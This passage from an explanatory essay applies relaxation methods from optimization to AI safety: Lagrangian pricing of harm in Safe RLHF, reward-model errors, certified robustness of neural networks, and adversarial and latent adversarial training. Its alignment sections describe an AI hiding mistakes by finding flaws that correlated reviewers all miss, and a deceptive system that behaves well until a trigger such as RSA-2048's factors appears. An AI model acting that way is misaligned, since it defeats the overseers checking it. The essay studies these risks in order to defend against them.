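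The problem can be easier when the graph has a special structure. For graphs where no vertex has more than d edges, Buhai and colleagues improve the constant by an amount proportional to 1/(d log d). They choose a random hyperplane, shift each vertex's position slightly according to where its neighbors lie relative to the hyperplane, and then assign all the vertices at once. They also show that this improvement is the best possible up to logarithmic factors in d. Earlier researchers had already found fast exact methods for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges.

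NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP, but it does not determine how long an exact solution must take. For lower bounds on that time, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT, a basic NP-complete problem, on n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it does not affect the Max-Cut result, which depends only on P ≠ NP.

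### Repairs without a guarantee

Many practical problems have no rounding procedure with a useful guarantee. An analyst who uses Lagrangian relaxation can instead try to repair the relaxed solutions found during the search for good Lagrange multipliers. Fisher calls a systematic repair of this kind a *Lagrangian heuristic*, and Gaudioso describes several for particular applications.

A simple heuristic for budgets drops projects, starting with the least value per unit of cost, until the plan is affordable. It then adds any permitted projects that fit, starting with the most value per unit of cost. In the four-project problem, a price of 3/4 selects A and D, which overspend by 2. The heuristic drops D and leaves A, worth 16. At a price of 2, the relaxed plan is B alone, and the heuristic adds D for a total of 14. The analyst keeps the plan worth 16 and compares it with the best bound of 18.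 Fisher notes that one could stop there with a plan proven to be within about 12% of the optimum.

The same heuristic fails in the two-project example. When the price is low enough to select both projects, it drops the large one, and at higher prices it keeps the small one or adds it first. It therefore returns a plan worth 2 at every price, while the best bound is 101. The gap means that either the plan or the bound is bad, and trying the large project alone shows that the plan is. Although a heuristic gives no guarantee in advance, an analyst can still use a bound to judge how good its answer is on a particular instance.

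Frangioni (2004), in *About Lagrangian Methods in Integer Optimization*, argues that analysts who repair only the last plan often ignore useful information. Any method that proves its prices are the best must also produce a weighted average of relaxed plans that satisfies the missing constraints. In the four-project problem, this average is half "A and D" and half "A alone." Both plans include A, so an analyst could keep it and decide only whether to include D. The weights can also serve as probabilities for randomized rounding.

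### When no repair is needed

A relaxation is *exact* if its optimum equals that of the original problem. A linear programming relaxation of an integer program is exact if every corner of its feasible region has whole-number coordinates, because a linear objective has an optimum at a corner.

At a corner, enough constraints hold with equality to determine every variable. If the constraints contain only whole numbers, the variables are fractions whose denominator is the *determinant* of the matrix of coefficients in those equations. For vertex cover on a triangle, the equations are x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. Their determinant is 2, and the solution is x = y = z = 1/2. If every square block of the constraint matrix has a determinant of −1, 0 or 1, the matrix is *totally unimodular*, and every corner has whole-number coordinates whenever the constraints' limits are whole numbers.

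Vertex cover has this property on *bipartite graphs*, in which the vertices form two groups and every edge runs between them. A square is bipartite, so its relaxation is exact. Setting every variable to 1/2 gives the optimal value, but that solution isn't a corner. An analyst who uses a solver that returns corners will therefore avoid it, along with the factor-of-2 loss from rounding.

Shortest-path problems are also totally unimodular, but side constraints can destroy this property. In Frangioni's example, a network must carry several messages, each along a single path. Routing one message alone is an easy shortest-path problem. When the messages share links with limited capacity, the problem is NP-hard and the LP may split a message between paths. David notes that adding enough constraints can make an LP exact, but the number required is usually exponential.

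Semidefinite relaxations can be exact where the usual linear ones give loose bounds. For the largest independent set in a complete graph with 1,000 vertices, the linear relaxation with one constraint per edge gives an upper bound of 500, while a semidefinite relaxation due to László Lovász gives the true answer, 1. Lovász's relaxation is exact for all *perfect graphs*, a large family that includes complete and bipartite graphs.

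A relaxation can also be exact on one instance but not in general. Goemans and Williamson tested their Max-Cut method on ten problems derived from traveling-salesman data. On five, the best rounded cut equaled the bound and was therefore optimal. On the other five, they needed further information from the relaxation to prove their cuts were optimal.

An exact relaxation may be no easier to solve than the original problem. If the relaxed value of each edge is θ/π instead of (1 − cos θ)/2, rounding with a random hyperplane preserves the objective value on average, so the relaxed optimum equals the value of the best cut. But this objective isn't linear in the matrix entries, and maximizing it is NP-hard because finding the best cut is. Goemans and Williamson instead use an objective they can optimize and accept a loss of up to 12%.

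### What would count as rounding in alignment

The relaxed solution alone can't guarantee how good a rounded solution will be. That requires analyzing the rounding procedure against the relaxation's bound. On the complete graph with ten vertices, for example, vertex cover and independent set share a relaxed solution that assigns 1/2 to every vertex, but threshold rounding works only for vertex cover. For independent set, rounding up violates every constraint and rounding down leaves an empty set.

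An alignment researcher whose design works with a perfect overseer is therefore in the same position as the analyst with half of project D. A rounding procedure would turn any such design into one that works with a real overseer, with a proof of how much worse the new design could be. Protocols in which AI systems debate before a human judge are among the closest candidates, because they are meant to replace a judge who can check everything with one who can't.

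Repeated review is a simpler candidate, modeled on set cover. If each of nine reviewers misses a given flaw 37% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all nine miss it about once in 7,700 times. In set cover, the analyst makes the rounding passes independent by flipping separate coins for each. But reviewers may have had the same training, or be copies of the same AI model, and so may miss the same things. If they all miss the same 5% of flaws, adding reviewers like them can't reduce the miss rate below 5%. An AI system trying to hide its mistakes could also look for flaws that all the reviewers miss.

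The Max-Cut guarantee is also hard to copy, because it limits only the average loss. This is acceptable for Max-Cut, since a cut that misses a few edges is only slightly worse. But an AI system that behaves well in 88% of situations may cause a disaster in one of the others, so a useful guarantee would have to cover the worst failures as well as the average. Set cover is closer to this standard because every village must have a clinic. The analyst can check this with a list of villages, but nobody has a list of all the situations an AI system will meet.

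Developers mostly work as an analyst does with a Lagrangian heuristic. They start from an idea that would work under ideal conditions, adapt it to real ones, test the result and fix what fails. This may work well, but they lack the bound and the feasibility check that an analyst uses to judge a repair.

A more modest goal would be a proof that depends on a measurable condition. For repeated review, the condition could be a limit on how often all reviewers miss the same flaw. Developers could estimate that rate by planting known flaws and counting how many all reviewers miss, though the estimate would apply only to flaws similar to the planted ones.

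## Putting a price on safety constraints in language-model training

Some language-model developers define a helpfulness score to maximize and a limit on harm, then replace the limit with a penalty for harm during training. This is literally Lagrangian relaxation, so we can check whether it gives a bound on the best helpfulness score achievable within the limit, and how far the trained model falls short of that bound.

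### Training from human feedback

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly sampling the next word from a set of probabilities. It is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of every possible reply to each prompt. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* shifts those probabilities toward replies that people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version in which people picked the best of four replies to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, then trained the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the model's writing style, but used 60,000 for summarizing articles.

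A single reward combines helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked people to rank replies separately on each, and to mark a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Labelers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, but on only 62% when they gave one overall preference. *Safe RLHF* then trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a *cost model* C, which gives harmful replies a positive number and harmless ones a negative one.

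The problem they wanted to solve was to maximize the average of R, subject to C ≤ 0 for every reply. Reinforcement learning works with averages and can't easily enforce a limit on every possible reply, so they limited the average cost instead. They then priced that limit, which gives the objective

average of R − λ × (average of C − limit).

Training alternates between improving the model at the current price λ and adjusting λ. The price rises when the recent average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. This resembles the rule for the budget price, except that the update applies to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.

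Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round on. Human labelers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness, which on the standard scale corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. The researchers then tried seven fixed prices between 0.01 and 100. The extreme prices improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable price.

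With a limit of 0, the average version is a relaxation of the original problem, because a model whose replies all have a cost of at most 0 also has an average cost of at most 0. But in the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3. A model whose replies all have a cost of −1 satisfies the original constraint but violates the new one, so the new problem is no longer a relaxation. It isn't a restriction either, because a model can average −3 and still give some harmful replies.

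### Two replies to one prompt

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways. One reply has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, the other has a reward of 0 and a harm of 0, and average harm may be at most 0.4. If the model gives the harmful reply with probability p, the Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.4), where λ is the weight on the harm constraint.

| Price λ | Best policy | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always the harmful reply | 1 |
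| 1/2 | Always the harmful reply | 0.7 |
| 1 | Any mixture (tied) | 0.4 |
| 2 | Always the harmless reply | 0.8 |

The best price is 1, which gives a bound of 0.4. A model that gives the harmful reply 40% of the time meets the limit and earns 0.4, so there is no gap. A deterministic model, which always gives the same reply, can meet the limit only with the harmless one, which earns 0. Its bound is still 0.4, so the gap is 0.4.

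The four-project problem had a gap because nobody can fund half of project D, whereas a language model can give a reply 40% of the time. This works only if the model samples its replies. If the developer sets this model to give only its most likely reply, it always gives the harmless one and scores 0. With a limit of 0.6, the optimal model would give the harmful reply 60% of the time when sampling, but every time under that setting.

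Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the *duality gap*, the difference between the best Lagrangian bound and the true optimum, is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). This holds because the achievable combinations of reward and harm form a convex set, even though the problem isn't convex in the usual sense. If a weighted coin flip decides which of two policies to follow, the average reward and average harm are both weighted averages of those of the two policies.

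A real network can't represent every policy, so a gap can return. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can approximate every policy to within an error ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε. They tested this with an agent that had to cross a river and avoid an unsafe bridge 99% of the time. They grouped neighboring squares of the map and forced the agent to treat all the squares in a group alike. The gap grew as the groups got larger. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) proves a similar result for language models that write database queries.

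These theorems don't give the size of ε for a particular model, and they apply to the best solution to the priced problem, which training may not find. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses Lagrangian relaxation to restore a model's safety after steering, which alters the model's internal activity to change its behavior. The paper states that the method guarantees neither a global optimum nor exact feasibility, because the problem is not convex. Without a global optimum, the final training score is not an upper bound.

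A gap can also appear when the agent must prepare for the worst of several possible environments, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a small example. The worst environment can differ from one policy to another, so mixing two policies no longer averages their results. In that example, the gap disappears when there is only one environment.

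### The price of drifting from the starting model

Even with no gap, the right price may not lead to the right model. At a price of 1, every mixture of the two replies is equally good, including always giving the harmful one. Suppose training starts at a price of 0.95 with a step size of 0.1. The price then cycles through 1.01, 0.97, 1.03, 0.99 and 1.05. The model gives the harmful reply in two of every five rounds, which meets the limit on average. But whenever the developer stops training, the current model gives that reply either always or never. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the update so that the final model approaches the optimum, though a limited network may only get near it.

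In practice, another priced constraint helps to break such ties. Ziegler and colleagues penalized their model for drifting too far from the starting model, partly because the reward model is reliable only for replies like those people have judged. They measured drift by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of

log(probability of the reply under the new model ÷ its probability under the starting model)

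over the new model's replies. It is zero if the two models are identical. Multiplying it by a price β and subtracting the result from the reward is Lagrangian relaxation of a limit on drift, apart from the constant β × limit. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but the analyst has to add it back to get a bound on the constrained problem.

Developers often choose β by experiment and never state the limit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings of OpenAI's InstructGPT models were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β could end with very different amounts of drift. In some experiments they therefore set a target for drift and adjusted β by up to 2% at each update, raising it when drift was above the target and lowering it when drift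 was below.

Suppose the starting model gives each of the two replies half the time, and β is 0.1. The best policy then satisfies

p ÷ (1 − p) = e^((1 − λ)/0.1).

At a price λ of about 1.04, the only optimal policy gives the harmful reply 40% of the time, and a small change in the price changes p only a little. This makes it practical to find the price separately. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) calculates the best price first, then trains the model once. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) finds the price from a small set of prompts and applies it as the model writes, without changing its weights.

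### Harm that the average hides

A limit on average harm still allows harmful replies to particular prompts. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation." If the reply to one prompt has a harm score of −10 and the reply to another has a score of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second reply is harmful. Making the first reply even more cautious would let the model do more harm elsewhere and still pass.

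They found this in real models. The Alpaca-7B model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.50 on their test prompts, far below 0, yet the cost model rated 9.4% of its replies unsafe. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Safe RLHF gave an average cost of −6.92 and left 23% of replies unsafe.

Their alternative, RePO, penalizes positive costs but gives no credit for negative ones. The share of unsafe replies fell to 3.9% on Alpaca and 8.5% on Llama. The reward model also rated RePO's replies slightly more helpful than the original models' and Safe RLHF's slightly less helpful. A stricter limit can't improve the true optimum, so this suggests that the Safe RLHF runs stopped short of theirs. Peng and colleagues note that the zero-gap theorem probably doesn't cover limits on every reply. Excess cost can't fall below zero, so no policy can satisfy the limit with room to spare.

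A less drastic option is to limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average harm among the worst replies. In the two-reply example, with the harm limit still at 0.4, the choice has a clear cost:

| Harm must be at most 0.4 | Harmful reply given | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| on average over all replies | 40% | 0.4 |
| on average over the worst half | 20% | 0.2 |
| on average over the worst tenth | 4% | 0.04 |
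| for each reply | never | 0 |

Pricing these limits directly gives a bound of 0.4 in every row, so tail limits can bring back a gap even for randomized policies. This happens because mixing two policies doesn't average their tail harm. A model that gives the harmful reply 20% of the time has an average harm of 0.4 in its worst half, not the 0.2 that averaging would give. The average harm above a fixed cutoff does average across mixed policies, so one remedy is to count only that excess and then search for the best cutoff. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to improve the worst replies to each prompt.

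Tail limits have reduced performance less on real models. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's and can give extra weight to the worst replies. With CVaR weights, a 3-billion-parameter model gave safe replies to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but won fewer helpfulness comparisons. Three gentler weightings reached 96% with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. The constraint counts improvements anywhere in the distribution but ignores deterioration elsewhere, so it guarantees lower tail risk only if no part of the distribution gets worse.

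*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each training example, so the number of multipliers grows with the data. Prompts outside the training data still have no limit of their own. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks the safety limit as the model writes, and proves that replies are safe with a probability approaching one if the system solves the resulting decision problem.

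Developers also need to know whether the trained model satisfies even the average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety margin during training and then test the model on held-out prompts. If they can't be confident that the average cost is below the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. This is close to the feasibility check that most alignment proposals lack, but it relies on a learned cost model to measure the average cost. The cost model in the last round of Safe RLHF gave the wrong safety label to about 14% of test replies.

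### Paying the price

A price discourages harm but doesn't forbid it, so a large enough reward can lead the model to violate the constraint. Suppose the model finds a third reply with a reward of 3 and a harm of 2. At a price of 1, this reply scores 1 more than either of the others, so the model always gives it. If the price can adjust, it rises to 1.5. The optimal model then gives the new reply 20% of the time, which keeps average harm at 0.4, but all of that harm comes from the most harmful reply.

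*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty on harm instead of an adjustable multiplier. In this example, a fixed harm penalty rules out harm only if it is above 1.5, the most reward any reply offers per unit of harm. A developer who hasn't seen every reply can't be sure of that number. The drift penalty also weakens the effect of a high harm penalty. With only the original two replies, β at 0.1 and a harm penalty of 2, the model still gives the harmful reply about one time in 22,000, and no finite harm penalty reduces this to zero.

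A large enough error in the reward model can outweigh the drift penalty. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a million points to some gibberish that the starting model would write with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. A new model writes it once in a thousand replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08, so even with β at 2 the penalty is less than 0.2. A hard limit on drift wouldn't help much, since Ziegler and colleagues allowed a divergence of 8 in one experiment, about 100 times as much as this model needs.

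*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this can happen whenever the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are relatively likely. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real usefulness, the best policy under the penalty is more useful than the starting model.

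OpenAI used a different formula to train GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiply the two scores to get the reward. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful the reply is. A fully safe reply's reward equals its helpfulness score, which makes this a true relaxation of the problem that allows only safe replies. A reply with a minor violation can still get a higher reward than a fully safe one. For example, a reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets 0.63, while a fully safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets 0.6.

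Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training a model to refuse unsafe requests, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made replies safer when a request's purpose could be harmless or harmful, kept safety about the same for clearly malicious requests, and made the model more helpful overall. Multiplication removes the need to find a penalty weight, but it sets no explicit limit on violations, so developers have to measure afterward how often the model still breaks the rules.

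## Certifying neural networks by enlarging the set of attacks

Changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice can make a neural network mislabel it. To prove this cannot happen to a given photograph, a researcher has to consider the most damaging change an attacker could make. Relaxing the attacker's problem adds attacks that the real attacker could not make. A network that withstands this larger set also withstands the real attacks, so the relaxation can support a safety claim directly, which is rare in AI safety.

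### The attacker's problem

A neural network classifier scores each possible label and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose the network labels an image correctly, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. For each wrong label, the *margin* is the right label's score minus the wrong label's score. The attacker tries to minimize this margin. If the smallest margin the attacker can reach is above zero for every wrong label, no allowed change can fool the network, and the network is *robust* at that image.

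The usual attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the margin while staying within the limit. If PGD reaches a negative margin, the network is not robust. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed. A relaxation instead gives a lower bound on the margin under every allowed attack. If that bound is above zero, the network is robust, but a bound below zero doesn't show whether it is.

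The exact answer is hard to compute because of the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The rest of a simple network is weighted sums, which a linear program can handle. But each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete and that an early exact solver could take several hours to check one example on a network of that size.

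### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and we know that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, then y = z. If u is at most 0, then y = 0. Neither case needs a relaxation. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is *unstable*, and the relaxation replaces y = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

These enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A real ReLU stays on the two lower sides, but the attacker may now choose any point in the triangle, which makes the whole problem a linear program. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, the attacker can claim an output of 0.5 for an input of 0.

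The relaxed problem still includes every real attack, provided l and u are correct, because any allowed image gives each unit an input between its limits and an output that satisfies the three inequalities. Verifiers compute the limits one layer at a time, starting from the limits on the pixels. Loose limits in an early layer make the triangles in later layers larger, so the bound tends to get worse as networks get deeper.

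### The smallest failure

A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1 always outputs 0. If we relax the two units separately, the attacker can set x = 0 and assign an output of 0.5 to the first unit and 0 to the second, which gives a difference of 0.5.

| Method | Upper bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Let each output be any number from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Use a separate triangle for each unit | 0.5 |
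| Split on the sign of x, then use the triangles | 0 |

Each triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. The error arises because the relaxation ignores the fact that the two units always have the same output. If safety requires the difference to stay below 0.3, this network is safe, but the triangles can't prove it.

Splitting on the sign of x restores the exact answer, because both units return 0 when x is at most 0 and return x when x is at least 0. Splitting elsewhere, even into small pieces, shrinks the error without removing it. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, the triangles still give a bound of 0.05.

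Many fast verifiers replace the two lower sides of the triangle with one line, y ≥ αz, where α is between 0 and 1, instead of solving the linear program. In the example, the bound is then 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. Every α in this range gives a valid bound, and the best one, α = 0.5, gives 0.5 again. The slope α works much like the price u in the budget problem. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that one backward pass through the network is enough to compute a valid bound on the linear program.

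### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many verifiers of this kind. Salman and colleagues showed that nearly all of them belong to one family, which relaxes each layer's non-linear step separately. No verifier in the family can give a better bound than the tightest such relaxation, which for ReLU networks is the triangle relaxation. Applying Lagrange multipliers to the network's equations doesn't help, because the best multipliers give exactly the same bound.

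They then measured how good that best bound was, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives results for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. An image counts as an error if the network mislabels it or would mislabel it after some allowed change.

| Training method | ε | Errors with no attack | True errors under attack, from exact solver | Upper bound, best triangle relaxation | Upper bound, fast relaxation |
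|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To improve the relaxed bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver had an hour per problem and often ran out of time on the first two networks, so it gives only a range. The best triangle bound is still far above that range. In a second test on ten digit images, the smallest change PGD needed to fool such networks was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the change the relaxations could rule out. Salman and colleagues concluded that faster or slightly better versions of the same relaxation would not close the gap.

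As the last row of the table shows, a developer can deal with a loose relaxation by lowering the relaxed bound on the error during training, which steers the network toward weights for which the bound is tight. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) did this with a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. Training on the relaxation lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which holds against every allowed attack, whereas training on the attacks that PGD finds lowers only a lower bound, so a stronger attack might still work.

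Networks trained this way are less accurate. One that Salman and colleagues used, trained for ε = 0.4, mislabeled 68% of digits even with no attack.

### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each non-linear step separately and never split a problem into cases. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one unit at a time but uses a tighter relaxation. For example, take ReLU(a + b), where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. At a = 1 and b = −1 the sum is 0, and a triangle for sums between −2 and 2 allows an output of up to 1. But this point is a corner of the square of possible inputs, so it isn't an average of any other points there. A convex relaxation that tracks a and b separately can therefore rule out every output at that corner except 0. The paper's fast algorithm outperformed the best possible triangle method. The tighter relaxation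 would not help with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), because each unit has a single input.

Salman and colleagues had suggested combining relaxations with branch and bound, and this became the leading approach. The verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. Each case has one fewer triangle. If the bound is above zero in every case, the network is robust. With enough time the method settles every problem, but the number of cases can double with each split.

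An annual competition shows the current state of the art. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results presented in Lisbon in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent, adds cutting planes, and splits cases on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and settled 92%.

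SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, looked for an attack and then tried fast relaxations without splitting. It proved only 544 properties. It also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks, so the lack of splitting explains only part of its lower count.

The networks in the competition vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
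| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

VGG-16 was the largest network entered, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel, which made them easier than the network's size suggests. The transformers are closest in design to language models, and their developers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to verify them. Alpaca-7B, the small language model in the Safe RLHF experiments, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

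### When the bound is too loose

In the budget problem, even a loose bound limited how much better another plan could be. But verification requires a proof that the margin is above zero. A lower bound of −0.1 doesn't prove this any more than −100 does, although the first might need only a few more splits to rise above zero. A researcher can also try a smaller ε, which may give a proof against weaker attacks.

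Loose bounds also make networks hard to compare. One of the competition's benchmarks uses classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. These are the results for two classifiers of small color photographs, with each pixel allowed to change by 2/255 of its range:

| Network | Correct with no attack | Proven robust | Undecided | Possible robust share |
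|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The ranges overlap, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two, but a developer who looks only at the proven share will prefer the standard network. Choosing networks by their certificates favors those that are easy to verify, which are not always the safest.

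### What the certificate covers

A proof for every change of up to ε per pixel does not cover most of the changes that fog, a sticker on a road sign or a different camera angle cause in real inputs. The relaxation contains every attack the researcher specified, but the researcher may have left out attacks that matter.

The gap is wider for language. One benchmark, safeNLP, concerns a filter that should recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its developers generated many rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box that contains all the lists. A verifier can prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The box also contains many points that match no sentence, but these only make the proof harder. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and then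 the proof doesn't apply.

Verifiers can also be wrong about the network itself. Many model it with exact real arithmetic, while computers round at every step. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues report that 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Another entry, SobolBox, estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and searching. The range it finds lies inside the true one and can miss unsafe outputs, so its "safe" verdicts don't prove safety, as its developer acknowledges.

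### Descriptions in place of inputs

An AI system might behave well throughout training and then deliberately do harm in a situation it didn't encounter during training. Developers can test for this with *adversarial training*, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that cause bad behavior, and the developers train the first system to behave well on them.

Ordinary testing gives weak assurance against rare failures. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) considers a system that fails at random at an unknown rate. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand and the system has passed m tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is n / (m + n + 1). After a million tests, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles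 the tests, and a deceptive system would look for differences between them.

Paul Christiano's example of such a difference is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A deceptive system could behave well until it sees the factors. The adversary cannot trigger the bad behavior without factoring the number, but someone may well publish the factors one day.

Christiano's remedy, *relaxed adversarial training*, lets the adversary propose a description instead of an input, such as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048." An overseer then judges whether the system would behave unacceptably in a situation that fits the description. Christiano requires that the system can still behave acceptably easily enough under every permitted description, and that the adversary can easily find a description that exposes bad behavior if one exists. He would exclude descriptions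 such as "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone," because no system could pass.

Hubinger prefers to weigh each description by its likelihood, multiplying the chance that a matching situation will arise by the chance that the system would then behave unacceptably. If the situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and the system would then certainly behave unacceptably, the product is 0.001. An impossible situation gets almost no weight, so there is less need to ban it.

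The enlarged set contains every real input, since a complete copy of an input is also a description of it. But a computer can check the inequalities that define a triangle, whereas checking a description relies on the overseer's judgment. The overseer has to predict how the system would behave on texts that nobody can write yet. Hubinger proposes using a more capable version of the system as the overseer, along with tools for examining the system's internal workings. Because that overseer might be deceptive too, he suggests using an earlier version that the developers still trust.

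Verifiers compute a valid bound on the worst case. An adversary who tries a million descriptions and finds no problem, by contrast, may have missed one, so even with a perfect overseer, a failed search would not prove that no problem exists.

### Attacking the activations

In a more practical version, the adversary skips the description and changes the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers pass to one another. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) traces the method to work in 2024 and explains that it is appealing because the adversary can expose a weakness without an input that triggers it. If some pattern of activations represents "I have just seen the factors of RSA-2048," an adversary might produce that pattern without factoring the number.

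*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical setup for *latent adversarial training*. Write f(x) for the activations that a prompt x produces and δ for the change the adversary adds to them. The adversary chooses δ to maximize

loss on the harmless reply − loss on the harmful reply,

where a reply has a high loss if the model is unlikely to give it. The developer adjusts the model's weights to make the same quantity small. In this setup the size of δ must stay below 6, the adversary takes 16 gradient steps to find it, and the developer trains for 500 steps.

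Nothing in the method ensures that the set of activations within 6 of f(x) contains those of every real attack on the model. Suppose the rest of the model receives only one number. Harmful requests produce values from 1 to 9, harmless ones produce values from −5 to −1, and the training example sits at 4. With a limit of 4, the adversary covers 0 to 8 and misses real requests at 9. With a limit of 5, it covers all the harmful requests but also reaches −1, where the model would have to both refuse and comply, so no limit works for this example. Real models have thousands of numbers per word, and an attack that adds words to the prompt also adds activations.

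The set of perturbed activations usually contains patterns that no text produces and omits some that text can produce, so it is neither a relaxation nor a restriction of the set of real attacks. The adversary's gradient search, like PGD on images, may also miss the worst perturbation within the limit.

Random changes are weaker still. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains models to give their original replies despite random noise in selected layers. If an activation consists of 4,096 numbers, random noise typically moves it in any given direction by only about 1/64 of the noise's length, while an adversary who knew the most harmful direction could move it that way by the full length.

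Recent research has aimed mainly at cheaper training and wider coverage:

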